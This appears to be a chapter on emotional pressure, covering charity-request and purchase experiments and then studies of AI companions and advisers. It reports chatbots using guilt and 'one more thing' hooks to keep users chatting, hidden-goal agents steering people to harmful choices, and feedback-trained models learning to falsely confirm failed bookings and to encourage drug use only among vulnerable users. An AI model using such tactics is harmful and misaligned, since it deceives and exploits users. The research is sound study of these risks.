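Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, treat avoidance as a choice between states. They describe a shopper in a supermarket parking lot who is in a cold state and can choose whether to walk past a person who will put her in a hot one.

Salvation Army volunteers ring bells outside American shops before Christmas. Over four days in December 2009, researchers working with the charity placed bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. In half of the sessions, the ringers stayed silent and avoided eye contact. In the other half, they looked at each shopper, greeted her and said "Please give today."

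| Condition | Givers per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes | Total passings through the main doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell only, one door | 7.4 | $30 | 4,847 |
| Bell only, both doors | 12.4 | $63 | 4,682 |
| Spoken request, one door | 11.5 | $51 | 4,049 |
| Spoken request, both doors | 19.0 | $91 | 4,084 |

When a ringer stood at one door, asking aloud raised the number of givers by 55 percent and donations by 69 percent. It also cut traffic through that door by about a third, compared with when the ringer stayed silent. Silent ringers seem to have put off hardly anyone.

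The missing shoppers had probably used a third door, around the corner, which led through a recycling area. The researchers did not count traffic there because they did not realize customers could enter the store that way. To check whether differences between busy and quiet hours explained the drop, they returned in 2013 and counted traffic without bell ringers. The totals for the four matching sets of hours differed by only about 3 percent, compared with about 16 percent in the experiment. The evidence for avoidance is therefore good but not conclusive.

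Because donations rose even though so many people left, Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of those who avoided the ringer would not have given. They were escaping the discomfort of saying no. A purely selfish shopper who felt no such discomfort could have walked past without giving.

The spoken request also gave shoppers almost no new information, since they could already hear the bell and see the kettle, and the Salvation Army collected regularly in the area. A model in which only information and material payoffs matter cannot easily explain why glancing at shoppers and saying "Please give today" raised donations by more than half.

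But the words also made it harder to walk past politely, because ignoring someone who has just greeted you is ruder than ignoring a bell. Andreoni and colleagues think that the request arouses empathy, which makes people give or feel guilty. They accept that social pressure could also explain their results if a spoken request creates more of it than a bell does. Nobody measured what the shoppers felt, so the experiment cannot show whether they were moved by the thought of poor families or embarrassed in front of a stranger. Dana's assistant could arouse her empathy by mentioning her sister, but the experiment did not test whether software can embarrass someone as much as a person can.

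The detour to the third door was about 70 feet. Andreoni and colleagues value the time it took at 8 cents, based on normal walking speed and local wages, and they take this as the cost of saying no for a shopper who is indifferent between making the detour and not. The much larger figure of $3.75 need not conflict with this, because shoppers who made the detour must have valued avoiding a refusal at more than 8 cents, and the experiment doesn't show how much more. Refusing someone on one's own doorstep also takes longer than walking past a kettle.

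People can sensibly avoid requests that they would be glad to have granted, so avoidance does not show that they regret giving. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Andreoni and Rao, written requests made people much more generous, and those who gave were happy that they had.

In *Fair Weather Avoidance* (2014), Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues repeated the test at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska. Three of the seven researchers had run the Boston experiment. Young men stood at the right-hand door and sold $1 pins for a little-known kidney disease charity. On three days of normal weather, the share of shoppers entering on the left rose from 48.8 to 53.8 percent when a seller was present. About one in ten of those who would have used the right-hand door switched. That was far fewer than in Boston, where the charity was famous and the third door was out of sight.

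On the fourth day, the temperature was 0°F and almost nobody switched. This suggests that people weigh the discomfort of being asked against the discomfort of avoiding it, although a seller was present for only one hour that day. It also means that people who don't avoid a request do not necessarily welcome it, since avoiding it may be too unpleasant or difficult.

People also need to anticipate the pressure. They can hear a bell from the parking lot, but Dana may have no warning that the assistant is about to mention her sister. So she could open the chat every evening even if it leaves her worse off.

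### Coats ordered on cold days

When people do not foresee the effect of a passing state, researchers can study what they do after it ends. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalog orders for cold-weather items. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the customer is 3.95 percent more likely to return the item.

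The returns are more informative than the orders. A customer might sensibly order a coat on a cold day because she has just found out that her old one is too thin, and she would then have a good reason to keep the new one. If the cold instead made her overestimate how much she would want a coat later, she should be more likely to return it, and Conlin and colleagues found this pattern. The effect is small for such a large difference in temperature. Cold days might also attract hasty buyers, who would return more items even if they had predicted their tastes correctly.

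Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, studied a much more expensive decision, buying a car, using data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions. According to NBER's *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, people were more likely to buy a convertible when it was warm or sunny and a four-wheel-drive vehicle after a snowstorm, and they paid more for a house with a swimming pool when it was hot. Buyers usually keep cars and houses through many seasons, so the weather on the day of purchase should matter very little.

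These results show that passing states can affect purchases even when thousands of dollars are at stake, which experiments with free snacks could not establish. Weather is also useful because the seller does not control it, so it gives the buyer no information about the seller or the quality of the product. But it may direct her attention, and Busse and colleagues name salience as well as projection bias among the errors that could affect such decisions. On a sunny day, a buyer may think about driving with the roof down and forget about winter, without misjudging how much she would enjoy the car in either kind of weather. These studies support the general model of projection bias, but they don't show that a salesperson can exploit it, because weather is not an emotional appeal.

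### Whether buyers change their minds in time

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day* reports that the car study's researchers suggested laws to help people make major purchases in a "cool" state. Such laws could, for instance, give sellers an incentive to let buyers calm down before signing a contract. A right to cancel afterwards is more familiar, but it undoes a mistaken purchase only if the buyer uses it.

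The catalog orders show that some buyers reverse purchases that a passing state had encouraged. But these buyers returned the items under a retailer's policy, and people may use a legal right to cancel more or less often. Return data also leave out customers who regret a purchase but don't think sending it back is worth the trouble.

A total count of returns or cancellations would be weak evidence about emotion, because people also send back coats that do not fit. Conlin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing orders placed in different weather, since cold weather on the day of the order does not make a coat more likely to be the wrong size. Regulators could study cooling-off laws in the same way, by comparing cancellations after high-pressure sales with cancellations after ordinary ones.

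Customers may need a right to cancel even if few of them use it. Most households near Chicago apparently never noticed the flyer that offered them a way to avoid the solicitor, and buyers may also overlook a cancellation clause. The right can also work without being used. In the cooking kit example, it led the seller to charge less, and nobody canceled.

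## Audits, user experiments and training studies of conversational AI

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the emotional appeals that chatbots can make when a user tries to leave. It focuses on companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer.

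De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye, with phrases such as "gtg" or "talk to you later", in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations in two newer collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, so the most engaged users are the ones who most often tell an app that they are about to leave.

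### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the chatbot and then sending a goodbye. Two people classified the chatbot's reply. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4 percent) used at least one of six manipulative tactics, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is built around well-being and produced none, so the rate across all six apps was 31 percent. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said that the number was much larger than the team had anticipated.

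These figures describe replies to a scripted goodbye, and most conversations do not include a goodbye. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often as people did in the three collections, between 4 and 9 percent of conversations would include one of the tactics. The audit also gives little evidence about intent, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training or something else. Users can create the characters on several of the apps, so some companions may be clingy because a user wrote them that way.

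Three preregistered experiments (four according to the abstract) measured the effect of the tactics. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, not knowing they would be paid for the extra time. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read such an exchange instead of chatting and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

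| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| The chatbot needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "One more thing" before you go | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
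| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. To find out why, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt right after the reply, and estimated how much of each reply's effect each feeling explained. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger led people to write more after every manipulative reply, but not to stay longer, which is consistent with users pausing to scold the chatbot. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

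The result for guilt is weaker than it looks. The experiment randomized the replies but not the feelings, which participants rated only after they had left. Someone who had just spent two minutes arguing with Jessie might well overestimate how angry they had been at first. De Freitas and colleagues also doubted from the start that anyone would feel much guilt toward a chatbot they had known for 15 minutes. Their second experiment found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of acquaintance, but it tested only the "one more thing" reply.

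The participants' messages suggest another motive for replying, which is that some people find it awkward to refuse even a chatbot. Among the 250 who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving and 43 percent were polite about it. When the chatbot had said that it needed them, more than half were polite, and one told it that it had been "more than enough". These 250 do not include people who closed the window without replying.

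### Tactics that need a falsehood and tactics that do not

Emotional pressure, as defined at the outset, creates no false belief. De Freitas and colleagues do not sort the tactics they study by truthfulness, and several would not meet this definition. A chatbot that begs the user to stay because it needs her implies that it has needs. If it has none and she believes it does, her guilt rests on a false belief, and the tactic is better called deception. One app tempted users with a selfie that the chatbot falsely claimed to have just taken.

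Other cases are less clear. "You're leaving already?" hints at disappointment but asserts nothing. The grabbed arm is role-play that nobody takes as fact. A chatbot that ignores a goodbye makes no claim.

The promise of one more thing is true as long as something follows. It works by delay, like the exam result that an assistant holds back from Dana. In the experiment, it had the largest effect on time, messages and words. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to quit the app, warn others or think the company deserved a lawsuit. So the tactic that can most easily stay truthful was also the most effective, and it did the least harm to the company's goodwill. A ban on deception, or customers' annoyance, may therefore not solve the problem. Part of the tactic's effect is innocent, however, because "what is it?" is a sensible answer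 to an unfinished remark.

Real conversations mix false statements with reminders of things the user already knows. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's chats with AI companions, quotes a chatbot called Alaric telling its user that "it hurts to see you remain stuck" when there is so much the user wants to do. The claim to be hurt is doubtful, but the user presumably knew the rest already, so that part is close to a pure reminder. A classifier that looked only for false statements would catch the claim of hurt and miss the reminder.

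### Attachment over weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave attachment more time to develop by having 2,028 British adults talk with a version of the language model Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked with it once and answered the closing questions a month later. The researchers controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern that shifts its internal activity in a chosen direction. The model joked, professed emotions and claimed experiences of its own at the relationship-seeking end of the range, and was cold and formal at the other. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or politics.

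In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment persisted. People felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, even as their sense that the model understood them declined.

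Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience *liking* and the drive to repeat it *wanting*, and one can change without the other. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk with a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters. Any method that infers what users enjoy from how attached they become would be wrong about these people.

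At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44 percent who did reported much more sadness at parting than the others (66 versus 36 out of 100). People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single chat, although they were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. On average, the relationship-seeking versions did not draw significantly more goodbyes, because the coldest version also drew many.

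Attachment grew over the month in Kirk's trial, while ten extra minutes of chat made no difference in De Freitas's experiment. These findings are compatible. A hook can work through curiosity without a relationship, but guilt toward a companion probably depends on one, and a 15-minute chat is too short to learn much about how guilty a user would feel after a year.

The month of conversation had little benefit. People felt slightly better right after talking with the relationship-seeking versions, but four weeks later their emotional and social health was no different from that of people who had talked with the colder versions. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

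A chatbot built for a specific purpose may do better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that openly tries to change how people feel about a breakup by helping them rethink their beliefs about it. The study compared people who had a single session with the chatbot to people who only filled in questionnaires, and reports a lasting drop in distress in the chatbot group. But the comparison group had no conversation, so having something to talk to may have helped as much as the new beliefs.

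Companies have caused larger emotional upheavals by changing their products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an analysis of Reddit posts from before and after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Replika users expressed more sadness and loss than ChatGPT users did when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and expected to mourn only a pet more. People who post about a lost companion are hardly typical users, and people often mispredict their own feelings. Still, a guilt appeal could draw on far more attachment in users like these than in the participants who had just met Jessie.

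### Advisers with a hidden aim

Keeping someone in a chat is a small effect compared with changing what they decide. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss decisions with an agent built on GPT-4o. Some were deciding on purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others on how to handle emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

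A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had secret instructions to steer the person toward a particular harmful option. A third agent had the same instructions and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| Share of cases that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28% | 61% | 60% |
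| Emotional problems | 13% | 42% | 42% |

(For purchases, the abstract gives 36 percent for the neutral agent and 62 percent for the manipulative one.)

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation when they decide about money. Harmful shifts were more common in those decisions, but this was also true with the neutral agent. Compared with that agent, the manipulative agent raised the rate of harmful shifts by 33 percentage points for purchases and 29 for emotional problems. With the abstract's figures, the increase for purchases is 27 points, which is smaller than the increase for emotional problems. The data therefore suggest that the purchases were harder to judge, and give little reason to think that manipulation works better on them.

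The study also provides less evidence about emotional pressure than its subject suggests. In the study, "emotional" describes the type of problem rather than the method of influence. The third agent used guilt in only 5 percent of its replies about emotional problems and 2 percent of those about purchases. It more often tried to make people feel good. It also sometimes invented facts, so false beliefs explain part of its success. Participants were choosing for an imaginary person and had nothing at stake.

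In a study that added stakes, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy or to choose between two investment funds or two food supplements. One group read one-sided information cards. A second talked with Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, which was given a covert goal and told not to deceive. A third talked with the same model, which was told to use manipulative cues. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or the model favored.

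| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model looks weak on health partly because nearly half of the people who read the cards switched without any AI. The cards presented the arguments as reviews by other users. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which may reflect its safety training. Comparing domains across the two experiments is even harder because Sabour and colleagues classified choosing a weight-loss medicine as a financial decision.

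Participants' decisions about money changed less than their opinions. In the finance group, 62 percent of those who talked with a model instructed to manipulate them staked a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 percent of those who read cards. Donations to a policy group and spending on the supplement did not rise significantly. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure, so a test in one country is a poor guide to results in another.

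In the policy conversations, 30 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to use such cues, and 9 percent did when it was given only a goal, but people switched sides about equally often in both groups. In Sabour's experiment, giving the model a list of strategies made no difference to the rate of harmful shifts either. In both experiments, giving the model a goal had more effect than telling it how to pursue it. Since the comparison was with static cards, much of the effect may be ordinary persuasion by a fluent partner who answers questions.

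Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear were followed by less change of mind. This does not necessarily conflict with the farewell experiment, in which a needy chatbot delayed people's departure, because staying for another half a minute is different from adopting a view. The causation may also run the other way, since a model may use guilt more often when it is failing to convince someone. Only an experiment that assigned guilt appeals at random could establish whether they make people less likely to change their minds.

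Participants in Sabour's experiment mostly found the manipulative agents helpful, and few suspected them, especially on emotional problems. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether warnings help. They had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface displayed warnings that identified the agent's tactics and objective during the conversation. The beliefs of people who saw the warnings shifted 78 percent less toward the agent's objective than the beliefs of those who didn't.

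That is a large effect, but it need not conflict with the finding that tired people cannot correct for their fatigue even when told to, because the warnings told people something new. Anyone who learns that her adviser is working against her should discount the advice, whatever she feels. Dana would gain less from a "guilt appeal" label beside the remark about her sister, because the remark is true and she has no reason to disbelieve it.

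### What training on approval selects

Experimenters wrote the hidden goals in these studies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to manipulate users without such instructions, simply because users reward manipulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all situations. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, let it talk to simulated users again, and repeated the cycle.

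Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the model learned to encourage them. The model also learned to say that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for urging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded this behavior, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged drug use only with them, while giving everyone else sound advice. It was not trained explicitly to look for vulnerable people, but treating the two groups differently earned the most approval. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

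As one remedy, Williams and colleagues had a second model discard harmful conversations before each round of training. The booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training still rewarded steering users, so the assistant learned a way to do it that didn't require lying. Under a similar filter, an assistant rewarded for long chats might stop saying "I need you" but still apply emotional pressure with the remark about Dana's sister.

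The simulated users have no feelings and were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward such behavior. Unlike an audit, however, it does show why a model says what it says. On Klenk's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what selected it. The researchers know that the simulated users' approval selected the model's behavior in this experiment, but nobody outside the companies knows what selected the replies in De Freitas's audit.

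Kirk and colleagues come closer to showing what real people would reward. Relationship-seeking versions appealed most in the first session, so developers who train on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much users want those versions in the long run. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway from Llama's default behavior to the level at which attachment peaked in their trial. The researchers suspect that training on short-term preferences caused the rise, but the trend would look the same if developers had decided to make their products friendlier.

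### Feeling, belief and choice in the same person

To tell whether a remark worked through emotion, a researcher would need to measure its effects on the user's feelings, beliefs and choice. Most of these experiments leave out at least one of these measurements.

| Experiment | Feeling | Belief | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, on staying | Recalled after leaving | None | Leaving or staying |
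| Sabour and colleagues | None | Ratings of the options | For an imaginary person |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Only enjoyment of the chat | Opinion before and after | Petitions and money |
| Kirk and colleagues | Mood around each chat, sadness at its end | Views about AI | Whether to say goodbye |

Kirk and colleagues covered all three, but they varied the model's whole manner for a month rather than single messages. That manner included professed emotions, and it changed what people believed. Those who had talked with relationship-seeking versions were more likely to think that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A participant who lingered over her goodbye may have had only a change of feeling, such as sadness at losing a habit, or her feelings may have followed from a new belief that she was leaving someone behind.

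The same ambiguity affects every appeal in which a chatbot presents itself as the injured party. A user can escape that kind of guilt by remembering that she is talking to software, as the participant did who told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol". Dana cannot dismiss guilt about her sister that way, because her sister is a real person. None of these experiments had a chatbot bring up a true fact about a person the user loves, so they may understate the effect of such a remark.

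## How emotional pressure could be written into a model of a person

To test the effect of a true remark about someone the user loves, an experimenter would first need a model of what such a remark can change. The parts of such a model already exist. Loewenstein's utility function makes the value of an option depend on how a person feels, Carroll and colleagues let a machine's actions change that feeling, and Boltzmann choice turns the values into probabilities of choosing each option. The model below combines these parts for Dana. The combination, its numbers and the speed at which her guilt fades are only illustrative.

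### A small model of Dana

Let p be Dana's confidence that her sister expects help tonight, and let g be her guilt, which is zero when she is calm. Leaving is worth

v(p) − g,

where v(p) is the value she places on leaving while calm, given what she believes. Staying is worth 3. A message can change p, g or both. Between messages her guilt fades, and suppose that it halves every ten minutes. Her choices also depend on an *inverse temperature* β, which multiplies every utility before the Boltzmann rule turns it into a probability. The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the better option. It equals 1 unless stated otherwise.

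In the reminder version, p is 1 and v(p) is 5 both before and after the remark. The remark raises g from 0 to 4, so the chance that she leaves falls from 88 to 12 percent. Ten minutes later, g has fallen to 2, leaving is worth 3, and she is equally likely to leave or stay. After twenty minutes, the chance that she leaves is 73 percent. To keep her for an hour, the assistant would have to repeat the reminder. If it mentions her sister every ten minutes and each mention adds 4 to g, her guilt just after each remark rises from 4 to 6 to 7 and levels off at 8. Adding the same amount each time is probably too simple, because people get used to appeals or become annoyed by them.

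A message puts emotional pressure on Dana if it changes her choice through g and creates no false belief. News often works through p and g together. Suppose that learning about her sister would take 2 off the value of leaving even if Dana stayed calm, and that it also makes her feel guilt worth 2. The new belief alone would lower her chance of leaving from 88 to 50 percent, and the guilt lowers it from 50 to 12. Half of the effect is then information and half is pressure. (In this example it does not matter which change comes first, but in general it can.)

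### Four ways to encode the remark

The simplest encoding lowers Dana's payoff for saying no, as DellaVigna, List and Malmendier did for households that turned a fundraiser away. If refusing the assistant lowers her payoff by 4, leaving is worth 1 after the remark, the same as after the reminder. But this penalty depends on someone asking her to stay, not on her sister, so a bare "please stay" should work as well as the remark. Dana could also avoid the penalty by setting a timer to close the chat for her. This encoding fits sulking better. In an example from *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996), Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel, who chose last time, sulks to get his way again. Gretel already knows what he wants to eat. Noggle thinks the sulking leads her to give Hansel's wishes more weight than she should, but it may simply make refusing him unpleasant.

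Battigalli and Dufwenberg's guilt formula explains the effect of the news but not of the reminder. They cite the social theorist Jon Elster's view that emotions are characteristically "triggered by beliefs", which could also account for the reminder's effect if an old belief can trigger a feeling again. One advantage of the formula over a bare guilt level g is that it assigns players no guilt for what others do. It would assign Dana no guilt for going to bed if a canceled train had already ruined her sister's evening.

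The small model uses state-dependent utility, which can represent the reminder directly because g can rise while p stays at 1. The weakness of this encoding is that it can fit almost anything, since a modeler can attribute any change of mind to some change of state unless she measures the state or commits in advance to what raises it and how fast it fades. Dana's model is testable only because it predicts specific numbers at zero, ten and twenty minutes.

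Emotion might instead change what Dana pays attention to. Noggle adopts the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions make their objects stand out. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious because her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of this so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. The reminder is true and tells her nothing new. A model could represent attention in Dana's case by splitting the calm value of leaving into 9 for sleep and −4 for her sister. If the remark makes her sister count double, leaving is worth 9 − 8 = 1. Liu and colleagues use weights of this kind in their artificial agent, where the agent's current state determines how much each goal counts. Their weights always sum to one, so the agent can give one goal more weight only by giving the others less.

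Attention and guilt thus produce the same choice, but different things would change it. If Dana has stopped thinking about sleep, a question about her plans for the morning should lead her to consider it again. If she feels guilty, leaving will still feel bad however much she thinks about sleep.

Emotion could also make Dana choose less carefully, as anger seemed to do in Gneezy and Imas's contest of thought, which the model represents with a lower β. Halving β reduces her chance of leaving from 88 to 73 percent, and a β of zero reduces it to 50 percent. Because lowering β never makes her stay more than half the time, it cannot explain the reminder's effect on its own. The general reason, given in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that Boltzmann choices depend only on the product of inverse temperature and utility, so a more careless person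 looks exactly like one who cares less about everything. This matters for *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring what someone wants from what she does. If Dana's β were halved to 0.5, an observer who assumed it was 1 would think that she preferred leaving by 1 instead of 2, but would still correctly infer that she preferred leaving.

The table shows the effect of a pure reminder under each encoding, with attention and noise listed separately.

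| What emotion changes | Value of leaving | Chance that she leaves | What would undo the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | 1 | 12% | A way to leave without refusing |
| Guilt that depends on beliefs | 5 | 88% | There is no effect |
| State-dependent utility | 1 | 12% | Time |
| Attention | 1 | 12% | Thinking about sleep |
| Choice noise (β halved) | 5 | 73% | Choosing more carefully |

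A real remark may do several of these things at once. State-dependent utility is the best starting point for modeling Dana, because her guilt is about her sister rather than the assistant, and it feels unpleasant as well as changing what she does.

### What a program infers from mixed evenings

A program that learns Dana's preferences from her choices usually cannot observe g. If the assistant reminds her of her sister on half of the evenings, a program that assumes fixed utilities will infer that she is indifferent between leaving and staying. More records of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in this wrong inference.

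*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the program's input. It proves that the standard method, which fits one Boltzmann utility to all the data, ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. This ranking can go wrong once there are three options. Suppose Dana is calm on 60 percent of evenings and guilty on 40 percent, and the assistant also offers her a two-hour chat.

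| Evening | Leave now | Chat for half an hour | Chat for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (60%) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Guilty (40%) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose also that she always takes whichever option is worth more to her at the time, and that the program's data include each pair of options equally often. Leaving beats each of the other two on 60 percent of evenings, so it scores 0.6. The half-hour chat beats leaving on 40 percent of evenings and always beats the two-hour chat, so it scores 0.7. The program therefore ranks the half-hour chat first, yet leaving is her favorite on most evenings and has the higher average value (3.4 against 3). The error comes from including the two-hour chat, which is never her first choice; without it, the program would have ranked leaving first.

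*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known defect of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. The paper notes that common methods of training chatbots on human preferences have the same defect. The size of the problem depends on how decisive people are. If Dana chose by the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, leaving would still lead narrowly, 0.63 to 0.58.

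Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of values for each option instead of a single value. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tried this on human ratings in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, and the method detected the conflict although nobody had labeled it. When they then made the system avoid options with a wide range, it became much less likely to prefer replies in which a user had tricked a chatbot into breaking its rules.

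The same caution could backfire for Dana. Leaving is worth either 5 or 1 to her, while the half-hour chat is always worth 3. A system that avoided wide ranges would therefore tend to keep her chatting. A wide range shows that a hidden state matters, but it doesn't show which state to trust.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another warning sign that information is missing. It gives each sequence of choices a hidden factor that stands in for whatever the record leaves out, and uses the factors' size to estimate how much is missing. With one factor for each evening, a program might detect evenings when something unrecorded influenced Dana. But the factor stays constant within a sequence, so it can't track her guilt, which can rise and fade during a single chat.

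Choices also don't show which option the remark affected. It may have lowered the value of leaving from 5 to 1 with staying still at 3, or raised the value of staying from 3 to 7 with leaving still at 5. Dana leaves 12 percent of the time in both cases. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that to recover a single reward from choices, analysts need an extra restriction, such as fixing the value of one reference action in every state. An analyst who fixes staying at 3 has assumed that the remark made leaving worse. If it actually made staying better, the analyst will predict Dana's choices correctly but be wrong about whether the remark hurt her.

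### Unpleasant and pleasant pressure

This difference affects what an assistant learns to do. Suppose it can answer Dana's goodbye in three ways. It can say goodnight, it can remind her of her sister, which takes 4 off leaving, or it can charm her until she is infatuated with it, which adds 4 to staying. If she stays, she chats for another 30 minutes. The table gives the average score of each reply under four objectives, allowing for her occasional mistakes.

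| What the assistant maximizes | Goodnight | Guilt | Infatuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the chat | 4 | 26 | 26 |
| Value to Dana as she feels it | 4.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Value of her choice to calm Dana | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Minutes, leaving out any effect through her feelings | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An assistant that maximizes the minutes Dana spends with it gains equally from Dana's guilt and infatuation. One that maximizes felt value has no reason to use guilt but a strong reason to make Dana infatuated. Rewarding an assistant for its users' happiness therefore protects them only from unpleasant pressure.

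*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) opens with a blogger who unintentionally fell in love with a chatbot. The blogger chatted for hours without breaks, enjoyed it more than talking to almost anyone else, and afterwards described having been "emotionally hijacked". A moment-by-moment measure of enjoyment would have given those hours a high score. Kirk and colleagues use the term *social reward hacking* for an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn the AI short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognize an outside attacker and defend themselves.

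In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked moderately warm versions of the model best, and stronger warmth put them off. An assistant trained on felt value would therefore probably learn restrained charm, which is harder to notice than gushing. People found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, so helpfulness does not explain the extra appeal.

Scoring Dana's choice by its value to her calm self, as in the third row, discourages both tactics, but it does so by giving her cold self authority over her hot one. The method in the last row avoids choosing between the two selves. It follows *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), which calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what the AI's reward for it should be and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. Carroll and colleagues give moods as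 an example in their paper on manipulation by AI systems. The designer scores each reply as if the delicate state were what it would have been after a default reply, such as a plain goodnight.

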